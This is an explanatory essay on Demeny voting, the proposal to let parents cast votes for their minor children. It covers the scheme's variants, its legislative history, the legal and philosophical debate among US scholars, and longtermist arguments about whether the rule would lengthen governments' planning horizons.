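# Demeny voting: giving parents votes to cast for their children

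## What Demeny proposed, and the different schemes that share the name

Demeny voting is an electoral rule that lets parents cast votes for their children who are too young to vote. Where the voting age is 18, a couple with three young children normally casts two votes, as many as a childless couple. Under Demeny voting the parents cast five, two for themselves and one for each child. When the eldest child turns 18, that child votes independently and the parents cast four.

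In *The Disfranchisement of the Elderly, and Other Attempts to Secure Intergenerational Justice*, the philosopher Van Parijs (1998) estimated that the rule would have enlarged the United States electorate by about half in 1960 and by a third in 2000, when children made up a smaller share of the population.

Some supporters argue that children belong to the political community and that nobody votes on their behalf. Others expect parents' votes to make governments plan further ahead, which would benefit future generations. Writers with these different aims have attached Demeny's name to different schemes.

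### One paragraph in 1986

Paul Demeny is a Hungarian-born demographer who spent much of his career at the Population Council, a research organisation in New York. He proposed the voting rule in a 1986 article, "Pronatalist Policies in Low-Fertility Countries". Yamaguchi (2021) notes in *代理投票の擁護* ("A Defence of Proxy Voting") that the rule takes up a single paragraph of the article, as one of four proposals for raising the birth rate. Demeny objected that children go without a vote for some 18 years, and proposed to "let custodial parents exercise the children's voting rights until they come of age" (passage reproduced by Johannes Jäger in a post for the Law Library of Congress). His purpose was to "make the political system more responsive to the young generation's interests" (quoted in Bonatti and Lorenzetti (2022), *Long-Term Economic Implications of Demeny Voting*).

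Twenty-five years later, in *Population Policy and the Demographic Transition* (2011), Demeny returned to his old proposals and explained more clearly how this one would lead to more births. Low fertility makes a population older, and older voters come close to a majority. Legislators then attend mostly to people with few years left to live, while the youngest, who have the most years ahead, have no votes. Votes cast by parents would partly offset this. Demeny now described the reform as "not a population policy measure proper", but as one that could give such measures a better reception in parliament. His other three proposals aimed at fertility directly: a full wage for a parent who stays at home to raise a large family, better pensions and health care in old age for people who have raised more children, and a civilian service for young adults that exempts those who become parents.

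So the votes were meant to change laws, and the laws to change the number of births. Demeny told Herche (2011), in the interview *Demographic Changes and Challenges in Europe*, that he did not think of the rule as "a fertility-stimulating measure", though the recognition of parents might have "some effect". Others understood him to be claiming more. *Demeny Voting and Its Impact* (Demeny, Aoki and colleagues, 2011) records a round table in which the economist Noriyuki Yanagawa credited Demeny with presenting extra votes as an incentive to have children, and the printed summary lists a recovery of the birth rate among the expected effects. Demeny replied by naming other measures that should accompany the voting rule, such as a wage for raising a third or fourth child. His own article and interview are the better guide to what he meant, and in both the effect on births is indirect.

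Demeny did not expect a parliament to pass the proposal. He granted that one objection was "no doubt valid": an electorate weighted towards older voters would block a reform that reduced their share of the vote. He still thought the proposal worth advocating as a way to draw attention to the bias and honour the parents who raise the next generation.

### Three schemes under one name

Demeny described a parental proxy vote, which belongs to the child but which a parent casts until the child reaches voting age. A parental plural vote is an extra vote that parents receive for having children, and it belongs to the parent. A future-generations vote is an extra vote that some or all voters receive and are asked to cast on behalf of people who will live later. The table applies each scheme to the family of five, assuming that parents receive one vote per child under the parental schemes and that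 every voter receives a future-generations vote.

| | Parental proxy vote | Parental plural vote | Future-generations vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes the family casts now | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Votes the childless couple casts | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Owner of the extra vote | The child | The parent | Each adult voter |
| When the eldest turns 18 | Her vote passes to her; her parents cast 4 | She gains a vote of her own; her parents drop to 4, unless the law lets them keep the extra one | Her parents still cast 4; she casts 2 |
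| Whom the vote should serve | The child | The parents and their family | People who will live later |

The proxy and plural schemes yield the same vote totals but differ in what the parent owes the child. Under a proxy scheme, the parent holds the child's vote in trust and can betray that trust. Jäger reports that some German supporters of the proxy vote have accepted that a child might sue a parent over how to cast it. Under a plural scheme, the extra vote belongs to the parent, who answers to nobody for it. The schemes can also differ in when the vote ends. Van Parijs describes a French bill of around 1930 that offered each father one extra vote for every child under age, plus one more that could not belong to any child because he would keep it for life.

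JD Vance conflated proxy and plural voting in a July 2021 speech, while he was running for the US Senate. He proposed a proxy scheme in which all children would get votes and their parents would control those votes. But he argued that parents should have more power at the polls than people without children because they have more invested in the country's future, which is an argument for plural votes. If the extra votes really are the children's, parents of three have no more political power of their own than their neighbours, because they are acting for three other citizens. Vance, who has since become vice president, called the idea a thought experiment during the 2024 campaign.

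The future-generations vote has a separate origin in the literature on longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority because most people who will ever live may not have been born yet. Longtermists look for ways to counter political short-termism, the tendency of governments to neglect effects beyond the next few years. John's *Institutions for Future Generations* (2019) lists 33 institutions and policies for this purpose. Its entry "Demeny Voting" describes an additional vote that some or all voters "are told to cast on behalf of future generations". Parents' votes for small children have a separate entry, "Guardianship Voting for the Very Young". However, John's later chapter with the philosopher William MacAskill uses "Demeny voting" for parents' votes.

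The shift matters because the two schemes rely on different motives. A mother voting for her six-year-old acts for someone she knows and loves, who will probably outlive her by decades, while a voter with a future-generations ballot acts for strangers, many not yet born, guided only by the instruction to do so. Evidence that people use one kind of vote conscientiously is therefore only weak evidence that they would do the same with the other.

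Age-weighted voting is a different rule, which gives younger adults' votes more weight than older adults' votes, whether or not they have children. John lists it separately. Demeny was willing to combine it with his own proposal. He told Herche of a "radical version" in which every vote, including children's, would count in proportion to the average life expectancy at the voter's age, so a three-year-old's vote would count several times as much as a grandparent's.

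Outside the longtermist literature, writers use the name more consistently, but not uniformly. Sanderson and Scherbov (2007), in *A Near Electoral Majority of Pensioners*, apply it to parents voting as proxies for children too young to vote, which matches Demeny's text. Bonatti and Lorenzetti use the same definition but also count proposals to let children vote in person from the age of six as "an extreme version" of the rule, although parents would not cast their children's votes under those proposals. Yamaguchi calls the idea proxy voting instead, partly because it predates Demeny and partly because the proxy need not be a parent. The proxy could be a young adult who has just gained the vote and might know a teenager's interests better, or someone the state draws from the electorate by lot.

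### Who fills in the ballot

Two parents cannot both cast one child's vote, so every detailed proposal has to specify how they share the children's votes. At the 2011 round table, Demeny said he thought the simplest way was for mothers to cast their daughters' votes and fathers their sons'. In the example family, the mother would then have three votes and the father two. He also suggested that each parent could cast half a vote per child, which would give each of them two and a half votes. *What is an Ideal Election System?*, from the Japanese economic research institute RIETI, describes the half-vote as the usual choice of Demeny voting's advocates. Splitting the votes this way treats the parents alike, but the children's votes cancel out if the parents support opposing parties.

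Other proposals favour one parent. The sociologist Stein Ringen proposed one extra vote for any household with a minor child and gave it to the mother, because his research on family budgets had found that mothers put their children's interests first far more reliably than fathers. Van Parijs, who surveys these variants, also reports that in 1930, under pressure from feminists, the French lobby for parents' votes adopted a compromise in which the father would vote for the first, third and fifth child and the mother for the second and fourth. Van Parijs would reverse the order and start with the mother. Because many families have only one child, this would give mothers more votes, and he considers Ringen's finding a good reason to do so.

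Demeny voting is harder to apply when a child's parents live apart. Demeny's 1986 text refers to custodial parents, which settles who votes when one parent has sole custody but not when both share it. Legislators would also have to decide whether a child's vote could be cast by step-parents, or by parents who have no vote themselves because they are foreign nationals, under 18 or in prison. Van Parijs recommends rough, simple rules because he cares about the scheme's overall effect on policy, and so sees no harm in the wrong adult occasionally voting for a particular child. That reasoning suits someone who values the scheme for its results. But if the vote is the child's by right, a child whose parents are both foreign nationals has as strong a claim to a proxy as any other child, and the law would have to provide one.

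### Proposals and their legal fate since 1848

No country appears to let parents vote for their children today, although politicians have been proposing it for more than 170 years. In 1848 the Italian philosopher and theologian Antonio Rosmini drafted a constitution whose article 59, quoted by Bonatti and Lorenzetti, allowed only men to cast votes but let fathers, husbands and guardians vote for minors, wives and wards. In France, the poet and politician Alphonse de Lamartine looked forward in 1850 to a day when a father would have as many votes as there were people in his home. Henri Lasserre, a Catholic writer, proposed in 1873 to give every French citizen a vote from birth and have the male head of the family cast those of his wife and children. These plans had men voting for grown women as well as for children, and Jäger notes that the early French supporters hoped the family vote would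 bring a stable, conservative order after decades of revolution.

France came nearest to adopting the rule in 1923. The deputy Henri Roulleaux-Dugage had first introduced a bill more than a decade earlier, and the National Assembly now voted 440 to 135 to consider it together with votes for women. According to Van Parijs, Raymond Poincaré's government delayed, and an election and a financial crisis then pushed both reforms off the agenda. The wartime Vichy regime included a second vote for parents of three or more children in its draft constitution of 1943, but never put it into electoral law. Van Parijs knew of only one case of actual use, in the French protectorates of Tunisia and Morocco, where each father of four or more children had a second vote between the wars. That scheme still differed greatly from Demeny's rule, since a man with seven children had no more votes than a man with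 four.

The debate in Germany was mainly about the constitution. After 1945 German authors discussed three models: abolishing the voting age, giving parents extra votes of their own, and proxy voting. Jäger reports that neither scholars nor politicians took the first two seriously, because both had obvious constitutional defects. Members of several parties introduced motions for proxy voting in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, in 2003 and 2008, but the majority rejected both. According to an Italian Senate document, the sponsors of the 2003 motion wanted the right to vote to begin at birth, like legal capacity, and expected parents to take account of the child's growing maturity and leanings.

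Adopting the scheme in Germany would have required amending the constitution, the Basic Law, which sets the voting age at 18 and requires elections to be direct and equal. Most legal scholars read this to mean that citizens must both hold and exercise the right to vote personally. Even an amendment may be barred, because another clause protects the principle of democracy from amendment. Supporters answer that parents would gain no votes of their own and would only act as trustees. Opponents call the scheme plural voting in disguise. Whether the extra votes are classed as proxy or plural votes makes no difference to the count, but it could decide whether the scheme is lawful.

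At the round table in March 2011, Demeny reported with some surprise that article 22 of the Hungarian government's draft constitution gave an additional vote to women with a child. He believed it was the first time anyone had officially proposed the idea in a constitution. Parliament left the provision out of the constitution it adopted the following month.

The 2011 discussions had made Demeny's name familiar in Japan, and in April 2024 the governor of Osaka, Hirofumi Yoshimura, took up the proposal. SoraNews24's *Osaka governor suggests lowering voting age to 0 to curb population decline* (2024) quotes critics who objected that it would require a constitutional amendment and that Yoshimura's party would benefit because it does well among people raising children. In the United States, the law professors Joshua Kleinfeld and Stephen Sachs have argued that parents should have proxy votes because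 children are citizens with their own interests.

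## Do children have a claim to a vote that their parents cast?

Kleinfeld and Sachs (2025), in *Give Parents the Vote*, argue that a democracy owes its children representation at the polls, and that parents should provide it by casting proxy votes. Their argument has five steps:

1. Children are members of the political community.
2. Elections exist partly to protect members' interests, and every member's interests should carry equal weight.
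3. Young children cannot vote competently.
4. Where children cannot exercise a right themselves, the law normally lets their parents exercise it for them.
5. Parents should therefore cast their children's votes.

Few people would deny that children are members of the political community. Children make up about 23 percent of the American population, and nearly all of them are citizens. Being too young to vote does not change that. Kleinfeld and Sachs compare a child to an adult in a temporary coma, who cannot cast a ballot but remains a citizen whose interests matter.

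The claim about the purpose of elections is easier to contest, and Kleinfeld and Sachs acknowledge that they assume it. Some theorists value democracy mainly for its public debate, or for pooling the judgement of many people. On those views, parents can already speak up for children in the debate, and there are enough adults to pool judgement without them. Kleinfeld and Sachs rely on the history of the franchise. People with the vote did not reliably protect people without it, and Americans responded by extending it. They lowered the voting age to 18 during the Vietnam War, when the government was drafting eighteen-year-olds, more because of what those young people had at stake than because anyone thought them wise.

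Parents presumably vote with their children in mind already, but they would have more influence on politicians if they also cast votes for their children. Kleinfeld and Sachs estimate that parents who live with minor children make up 19 percent of Americans, the children 23 percent and all other adults 58 percent. A governor who has to disappoint either the parents or the other adults can now weigh 19 percent against 58 percent. With proxy votes, the parents' share would rise to 42 percent because it would include their children.

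### Does each person still count once?

The law professor Tom Ginsburg, whom Kleinfeld and Sachs quote, objects that giving more weight to people with families undermines the political rights of people who choose not to have children. He compares the idea to old property qualifications for voting.

Kleinfeld and Sachs reply that the extra votes correspond to extra people, so a family of five would cast five votes. For the same reason, they would let court-appointed guardians vote for adults who lack mental capacity.

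Children also add to adults' political power today, because American states draw electoral districts by total population. Fishkin (2025), in *It Takes a Village . . . But Let the Teenagers Vote*, imagines two neighbourhoods of 10,000 people that each elect one city councillor. Half the residents of "Familyville" are children, compared with 2 percent in "Retirementville", so Familyville's 5,000 adults have as much representation as Retirementville's 9,800. Fishkin thinks this is the right way to count children. Kleinfeld and Sachs object that it gives added influence to every adult in a place like Familyville, including those with no duty to any child.

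The reply to Ginsburg works as arithmetic. If the voting age fell to 16, older voters could not complain that the newcomers had diluted their votes, and it is hard to see why it would be unfair to add the same children's votes by proxy. But the reply doesn't settle whether a vote cast by a parent is really the child's.

The legal dispute in the United States also depends on whether children have a claim to a vote. Any state could adopt Demeny voting for its own elections. The rule would then also apply to the state's congressional elections, because the Constitution lets anyone who may vote for the larger house of a state's legislature vote for Congress too, but the state would gain no seats. The main obstacle is the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. In *Kramer v. Union Free School District* (1969), the Supreme Court struck down a New York law that kept adults with neither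 property nor children from voting for the school board. A childless voter could cite that case against Demeny voting. Kleinfeld and Sachs answer that the Court sought an equal voice for each resident citizen, and that this includes children. They add that the rule would survive even strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show a compelling purpose and a rule closely fitted to it. They also read the federal ban on voting "more than once" as a ban on casting more votes than the law allows.

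Stephanopoulos (2025) agrees in *Give Young Adults the Vote* that the rule would be lawful. Fishkin thinks the childless voter's claim is stronger than Kleinfeld and Sachs admit. The courts have not yet had to decide.

### Which parent, and which children?

Kleinfeld and Sachs adopt the usual half-vote for each parent, but let a parent with sole custody cast the child's whole vote. A mother with sole custody of one child from an earlier marriage and three children with her present husband would cast 3.5 votes: one for herself, one for the eldest and half for each of the other three. Where separated parents dispute custody, the state's existing family law determines who may act for the child. One drawback of splitting the vote is that a child loses half of it if one parent doesn't vote.

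Some children would have no vote under Kleinfeld and Sachs's proposal. They think a proxy should be an eligible voter, because otherwise people outside the political community would help to govern it. A citizen child of two foreign nationals would therefore have no vote, and neither would an orphan whom nobody has adopted. Kleinfeld and Sachs reject voting by orphanages, whose managers could cast thousands of ballots, and by court-appointed voting guardians, because parties would compete to control the appointments. Foster parents would not qualify either, since their authority is temporary and incomplete.

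Kleinfeld and Sachs argue that children without proxies would still gain, because they share most interests with children who have them. They call this kind of indirect representation inadequate for children in general, but defend it here on the grounds that few children are affected and their interests are similar. That is plausible for orphans when the issue is school funding, but much less so for the children of immigrants when the issue is deportation, on which their interests may differ sharply from those of most other children.

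### Is voting like a medical decision?

Fishkin accepts that children are members of the community and that politics serves them badly, but he denies that parents' authority over a child's own affairs extends to the child's vote. Parents can decide on an operation for their child because it mainly affects that child, whom they know best. But an election decides how a whole community governs itself, and the result binds everybody. Knowing one child well gives a parent no special authority over how a town divides its money among all its residents. Every voter, parent or not, has a duty to consider the whole community, including other people's children.

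Fishkin supports this with a 1980 study by the psychologist David Sears and colleagues, who found that voters followed their ideas of the collective good more than their personal advantage. He also disputes Kleinfeld and Sachs's leading example, the long school closures of the COVID pandemic, which they present as a case of children losing because they had no votes. Fishkin argues that the main conflict was among parents. White parents tended to want schools open, while Black and Hispanic parents tended to want teaching to stay remote. A 2022 study of national survey data by Emily Farris and Heather Silber Mohamed found "virtually no difference" between parents and other adults on reopening. If so, giving parents more votes might have changed little.

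Kleinfeld and Sachs (2025), in *What Is Voting For?*, reply that voting serves individual interests as well as the public good. For example, someone who fears crime has a personal stake in who becomes district attorney. They also point out that Fishkin does not trust voters' public spirit to protect women, Black citizens or the poor when those groups lack the vote, and ask why he trusts it to protect children. This is a good reply to the idea that children can do without votes, but it does not show that parents should cast votes on their behalf.

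Fishkin also objects that nobody can transfer a vote to someone else. An American adult can authorise a relative to make medical or financial decisions on their behalf, but not to vote. Kleinfeld and Sachs answer a similar objection about adults who lack mental capacity by noting that a proxy takes nothing from someone the law already bars from voting. That answer works for a toddler, who has no political choice to override, but poorly for a politically active seventeen-year-old.

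Fishkin would lower the voting age to 14. Citing research by Daniel Hart and Robert Atkins (2011), he argues that teenagers of that age resemble voters in their twenties in most of the ways that matter. The change would give the vote to more than a fifth of the people now under 18, and schools could teach politics around elections in which their pupils voted. Kleinfeld and Sachs fear that campaigns would aim their advertising and data-gathering at schoolchildren. They also doubt that teenagers would do much for infants, who would still have no votes. Even so, they could imagine accepting a lower voting age in exchange for proxy voting, since their argument applies to anyone below the voting age, wherever it is set. Fishkin urges them to add a lower voting age to their proposal.

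### Would parents vote as their children would?

Stephanopoulos judges electoral rules by alignment, meaning how closely parties, representatives and policies match what the members of a community want. He argues that excluding children makes alignment worse, and that parents' proxy votes would only partly repair it because parents are more conservative than their children. His main evidence comes from 2018 Pew Research Center surveys. He uses Generation X (born 1965 to 1980) to stand in for parents and Millennials (born 1981 to 1996) for young adults.

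| Percentage who hold the view | Aged 13–17 | Generation X | Millennials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government should do more to solve problems | 70 | 53 | 64 |
| Human activity is causing climate change | 54 | 48 | 56 |
| Growing racial and ethnic diversity is good for society | 62 | 52 | 61 |
| Same-sex marriage is good for society | 48 | 33 | 47 |
| Forms should offer options besides "man" and "woman" | 59 | 40 | 50 |
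| Donald Trump is doing a good job as president | 30 | 38 | 29 |

A second survey, the Cooperative Election Study, identifies parents directly. In the 2020 presidential election, 51 percent of parents voted for Joe Biden, compared with 67 percent of voters aged 18 to 29. In 2022, 48 percent of parents and 66 percent of young adults voted for Democratic House candidates.

Both comparisons probably overstate the gap within families. Stephanopoulos estimates that the typical parent of a minor was about 39, at the edge of Generation X, so many parents in 2018 were Millennials. The Cooperative Election Study includes no minors, and its parents include people whose children have grown up. When pollsters asked teenagers to compare themselves with their own parents, the differences were smaller. In 2004, 21 percent called themselves more liberal than their parents and 7 percent more conservative.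 In 2023, the figures were 23 and 14 percent. The remaining 72 percent in 2004 and 63 percent in 2023 chose neither. A parent's ballot would therefore misstate the views of a substantial minority of teenagers, but probably not of most.

It is also unclear whether proxy votes would favour one party. In a 2018 column that WRAL carried, Ross Douthat noted that Republican support is associated with higher fertility, but that single mothers and recent immigrants lean Democratic. He guessed that Demeny voting might shift power within each party's coalition more than between the parties.

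Stephanopoulos would give children's votes to young adults living nearby. A typical census block group, a small area of about 1,400 people, has around 328 citizen children and 192 citizens aged 18 to 29, so each young adult would cast 1.7 extra votes, or 2.7 in all. Nobody would have to match particular children with particular adults, so custody, fostering and orphans would pose no problem. The scheme does not depend on young people leaning left, and Stephanopoulos notes that Americans who came of age under Eisenhower or Reagan have leaned Republican.

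Kleinfeld and Sachs answer that an election should protect children's interests, which can differ from their preferences. Adults usually judge their own interests better than others can, so asking adults what they prefer is a fair way to serve those interests. This is often not true of children, which is why a parent consents to an injection that the child refuses. Kleinfeld and Sachs add that if teenagers' political preferences deserve weight, the law should let teenagers vote, and if they don't, there is no reason to find other voters who share them. Young adults also have less reason than parents to care about schools or parental leave.

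Stephanopoulos doubts that anyone can reliably determine a child's political interests, and he sees no reason why parents should do it better than others. A father may know that his daughter has asthma without knowing whether a national health insurance scheme would serve her well. Kleinfeld and Sachs respond that the same doubt applies to adults voting for themselves, and democracies let them vote anyway. This makes parents as qualified as other adults to vote on national questions, though no better informed. They have more of an advantage in school board elections, because they have seen how the schools are run.

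### When a mother and her daughter disagree

A mother has sole custody of her sixteen-year-old daughter. Their town is voting on a tax to pay for more buses. The daughter campaigns for the tax and the mother opposes it. The table shows how the mother's vote and the daughter's would count under each rule, assuming every young adult in the area votes and 60 percent of them favour the tax.

| Rule | For the tax | Against the tax |
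|---|---|---|
| Present law | 0 | 1 |
| Parental proxy vote, if the mother follows her own view | 0 | 2 |
| Parental proxy vote, if the mother follows her daughter's view | 1 | 1 |
| Voting age of 14 | 1 | 1 |
| Young adults cast children's votes | 0.6 | 1.4 |

Kleinfeld and Sachs would leave the choice to the mother. She could ask for a separate ballot and mark it as her daughter wishes, out of respect or to teach her about voting, but the law would not require her to. If she voted against the tax twice, she would still be representing her daughter, because parents have the authority to decide what their children's interests are. The daughter would have to wait until she was 18 to cast her own vote, as she does now.

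Fishkin thinks this leaves the daughter worse off than having no vote. Under present law she can try to persuade her neighbours, who all represent her equally. Under the proxy rule her own vote counts against her campaign, which he calls "democratic ventriloquism". Stephanopoulos would also prefer to let her vote herself. If the law did not allow that, he would accept two-fifths of her vote going against her, because he wants children's votes to match their views as a group.

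Kleinfeld and Sachs concede that the hardest question they face may be whether a parent who votes twice on the same moral outlook is simply counting that outlook twice. They compare the vote to a religious upbringing, which the child has a right to but the parent chooses. The comparison is more convincing for a child of six, who has no view on a tax for her parent to override and still couldn't vote if the voting age were 14. The case for proxy votes is therefore strongest for young children. Combining proxy votes with a lower voting age would remove many of the conflicts that trouble Fishkin.

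A parental plural vote, which belongs to the parent, faces objections that a proxy vote does not. It gives some citizens more votes of their own than others, so Ginsburg's complaint about equality and the legal challenge based on *Kramer* both apply in full. If parents get extra votes because they have a greater stake in the future or judge it better, it is also hard to explain why a single parent of five should get five extra votes. A proxy rule gives that parent five because each child has one vote. Fishkin's argument that parents have no special authority over the community's choices counts against both schemes, but his seventeen-year-old can object only to the proxy vote, because a plural vote would belong to her parents.

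## Would parents' votes make governments plan further ahead?

If children have a right to representation, parents should have the extra votes even if no policy changes as a result. Longtermists, however, want Demeny voting because they hope it would make governments give more weight to the distant future. They have written little about Demeny voting itself, and most of their reasoning for it comes from a related proposal, age-weighted voting.

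### What longtermists have proposed

John and MacAskill (2021), in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, sort the causes of political short-termism into three kinds. Epistemic causes are limits on what people know. Nobody can be sure what a policy will do in forty years, so even a well-meaning minister discounts its later effects. Motivational causes include impatience and self-interest. Institutional causes, such as an election two years away, keep even informed and well-meaning politicians from acting on what they know.

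John and MacAskill defend four reforms:

- independent research institutes within government that report on long-term trends
- a permanent citizens' assembly, chosen by lot, that gives advice on behalf of future generations
- a duty on legislators to publish the long-run effects of their bills
- an upper house of parliament devoted to future people, which they propose much more tentatively

John and MacAskill list Demeny voting at the end of their chapter as one of five further ideas that need more research, alongside longer election cycles and taxes on long-run harms. They do not argue for it, but they cite Japanese research on it as some evidence that members of a citizens' assembly would look further ahead if asked to represent future generations.

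MacAskill's *Age-Weighted Voting* (2019), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a fuller argument for shifting voting power to the young. People who do not exist yet cannot vote, but because generations overlap, giving the young more power gives somewhat more weight to the interests of people who will live later. MacAskill suggested weights roughly in proportion to remaining life expectancy. A vote would count six times at ages 18 to 27, five times at 28 to 37, and so on down to once from age 68. The effective median age of American voters, with half the voting weight on either side, would fall from 55 to 40. If politicians compete for the median voter, they should then look further ahead. MacAskill thought the idea needed much more investigation before he would endorse it.

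He considers the weights fair because everyone who lives a full life passes through every age band. In *Should Old Age Votes be Granted Less Weight?*, Gosseries (2022) examined two arguments for such weights and found neither conclusive. Demeny voting avoids part of this dispute, since every adult's own vote would still count once.

A commenter on MacAskill's post objected that people would go from no vote to the heaviest vote on their eighteenth birthday, and suggested giving extra votes to parents of minor children as one remedy. The commenter argued that parents care so much about their children that they may look further ahead than a childless 18-year-old, even though the 18-year-old has more years to live, and cited the importance parents place on good schools and safety. MacAskill replied that he found voting by surrogates "pretty interesting".

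The longtermist argument for Demeny voting needs four premises:

1. Voters act largely on self-interest, so people with few years left favour policies that pay off soon.
2. Demeny voting moves power towards people with longer horizons.
3. Parents cast the extra votes for their children, and look as far ahead as the children's lives will last.
4. Policies that serve today's children also serve people born much later.

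The argument's first premise seems to require selfish voters, while its third requires devoted parents. Another commenter suggested that these are compatible because even a narrow definition of self-interest usually includes a voter's immediate family. But by that definition, a 70-year-old grandmother may care about grandchildren who will outlive her by sixty years, which makes it less likely that older voters have short time horizons.

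### Do older voters look less far ahead?

Marginal Revolution's *Age-Weighted Voting?* (2019), a post on an economics blog, suggests that self-interested older voters may bias politics towards deficit spending and delaying action on global warming. The main evidence comes from the economist Gabriel Ahlfeldt and colleagues, who analysed 305 Swiss referendums and 82 from various countries. Older voters were less likely to support environmental protection, education and unemployment benefits, and more likely to support health spending. The researchers concluded that voters choose what benefits them at their stage of life.

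In *Empowering Future People by Empowering the Young?*, John (2023) replies that most of these referendums did not test how far ahead people look. A 30-year-old worker may vote for unemployment benefits because she fears losing her job this year. The environmental and energy votes are a better test. In the Swiss data, a 20-year-old was 10 percent more likely than an 80-year-old to vote for the environment. In the international data, age had no clear effect on environmental votes.

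Experience could also explain some of the differences. One of Ahlfeldt's studies examined a referendum on a new railway station in Stuttgart. Older voters tended to oppose the station, and the researchers suggested this was because they would have less time to enjoy it. A commenter on MacAskill's post pointed out that the project later ran far over budget and behind schedule, and that better-educated voters had opposed it too. Older voters may have learned to distrust official estimates. The commenter added that older people are more supportive of nuclear power, which is expensive to build but supplies electricity for decades.

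Psychologists measure impatience by asking people to choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. A commenter called Larks listed several such studies, most of which found older people more patient than younger ones. MacAskill answered that the delays in the studies he checked were too short (90 days in one and up to six months in another). A 21-year-old might take $5 today over $10 next month and still care more than a 60-year-old about money that arrives in 40 years. John reviewed more studies. Some found that impatience rises with age, about as many found that it falls, and others found no relationship. The three studies with delays of ten years or more were also inconclusive.

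David Moss and a colleague asked about 500 people whether it was better to save one person now or a larger number (up to a million) 500 years from now. Older respondents gave the future much less moral weight. In a later, nationally representative sample, reported in a comment on *Institutions for Future Generations*, older people also gave more priority to people alive today, but the researchers found no evidence that younger people were more likely to see future people as equally deserving of help.

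Old age could even make voters less selfish. MacAskill credits Christian Tarsney with the example of someone voting on their deathbed. This voter has nothing left to gain personally, so they can vote only on moral grounds.

In the most direct test of policy choices, the political scientists Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews asked 1,213 American adults to vote on a hypothetical reform of Social Security, the public pension system. The reform would impose taxes and benefit cuts for 5 or 40 years to prevent much larger ones afterwards. Age made no discernible difference to the answers. Opponents mainly doubted that the reform would work or that later politicians would keep the promise.

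John concludes that extra votes for the young would do little to reduce short-termism. His evidence also weakens the case for Demeny voting to the extent that it relies on parents being younger than other voters. But the studies compare age groups and do not separate parents from non-parents, so they do not test the commenter's suggestion that parents look further ahead because they love their children.

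### How many years would the rule add?

Any gain in planning ahead depends on how parents use the extra votes. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 200 parents have 42 years left to live, 580 other adults have 28, and 220 children have 72. Every adult votes, and every child has a parent who can vote on the child's behalf. Without Demeny voting, the parents cast 200 of 780 votes, or 26 percent. With it, they would cast 420 of 1,000, or 42 percent.

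One way to measure the town's horizon is to average, over all votes, the number of years that the person casting each vote looks ahead. If all adults consider only their own remaining lives, the average today is:

(200 × 42 + 580 × 28) ÷ 780 = 31.6 years

If parents cast the extra votes by their children's horizon, the average rises to:

(200 × 42 + 580 × 28 + 220 × 72) ÷ 1,000 = 40.5 years

If parents cast the extra votes based on their own horizon, it rises only to 33.9. Both results assume that parents think only of themselves when they vote today. The table also shows two cases in which they already vote based on their children's horizon.

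| How parents vote | Average today | With Demeny voting | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own votes by their own horizon, the children's votes by the children's | 31.6 | 40.5 | 8.9 |
| Every vote by their own horizon | 31.6 | 33.9 | 2.3 |
| Every vote by the children's horizon, both today and under the new rule | 39.3 | 46.5 | 7.2 |
| Their own votes by the children's horizon today, but by their own horizon once the children have votes | 39.3 | 40.5 | 1.2 |

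Devoted parents would add about seven years even if they never changed their minds about a policy, because they would have more votes. Parents who treat the child's ballot as permission to be selfish with their own would add the least. A commenter on *Institutions for Future Generations* raised this worry about the future-generations vote, though he thought it less likely than other outcomes. Another commenter, Rhys Southan, expected nearly everyone with a future-generations vote to cast both votes the same way. They might convince themselves that the policy they already preferred was also best for future generations.

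John cites a Japanese survey, which suggests that some parents would vote differently on their children's behalf: a sizeable minority chose a different party when asked to vote for their children. He infers that people tend to represent someone else when explicitly asked to. That supports a parental proxy vote more than a parental plural vote, which doesn't ask parents to represent their children.

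The average horizon can also rise without changing who wins. In the invented town, the other adults still cast 58 percent of the votes under Demeny voting. If they all look 28 years ahead, the median vote has a horizon of 28 years in every row of the table. Real adults differ in age and outlook, so the median would probably move, but not necessarily by as much as the average. MacAskill's shift from 55 to 40 is a change in the median, so it can't be compared directly with the 8.9 years in the table.

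### Do children's interests reach far enough?

John and MacAskill count partiality to family among the causes of short-termism. People who favour their relatives favour their contemporaries, because people who will be born a century from now are not yet part of anyone's family. Parents' devotion to their children makes them good proxies for those children, but it may give them little reason to help people who will live later.

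The interests of today's children and later generations sometimes conflict. Suppose a government borrows to pay for better schools and leaves the debt to taxpayers after 2100. Most of today's eight-year-olds would benefit from the schools and die before the debt came due. On other questions, the two groups' interests overlap only partly. A child with 72 years left to live has a strong interest in limiting global warming this century. But some of the carbon dioxide that people emit today will stay in the air for thousands of years, and the later damage will come after that child has died. The child may care about descendants, but the parent's vote would represent them only very indirectly.

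A gain of nine years is also small by longtermist standards. John and MacAskill note that humanity could have hundreds of thousands more years even if it lasts only as long as a typical species. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, argue that the case for longtermism is more robust for institutions than for individual action. Even so, Demeny voting matters to longtermists mainly if the extra years affect what happens over the following centuries.

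MacAskill accepts that planning a decade or two further ahead would probably help only weakly with very long-term outcomes. But he thinks it could matter for dangers expected in the coming decades, such as those from advanced AI and advanced synthetic biology. A catastrophe that killed everyone would prevent future generations from existing, so protecting today's children from it would also protect everyone who might come after them.

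The invented town partly supports this reply. If a catastrophe killed everyone in 15 years, each child would lose 57 years of life, each parent 27 and each of the other adults 13. The average loss per vote is 16.6 years today, and would be 25.5 under Demeny voting if parents cast their children's votes by the children's horizon. The increase is 8.9 years, the same as before, but here it would raise the voters' average stake in preventing the catastrophe by more than half.

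MacAskill also estimates that Americans should be willing to pay more than $1 trillion to lower the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, assuming 350 million people and a low value of $3 million per life. He argues that if governments spend far too little on these risks, political short-termism is a plausible reason. However, his estimate counts only what people would pay to protect their own lives. Today's adults therefore already have a strong reason to want the risk reduced, so if the government neglects it, the shortness of their remaining lives is unlikely to be the main explanation. Politicians' incentives and uncertainty about the danger are more likely causes, and Demeny voting would leave both largely in place.

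### What would politicians offer parents?

A politician who faces an election in two years would want to win the new votes quickly. Higher child benefits would reach parents before the election, while preparing for a pandemic in 2060 might never win votes. A commenter on MacAskill's post similarly predicted that under age-weighted voting, parties would court the young by promising to forgive student debt or abolish tuition fees. More money for families might please Demeny, who wanted governments to support people raising children, but it would do little for the longtermists' goal unless the spending also had lasting benefits.

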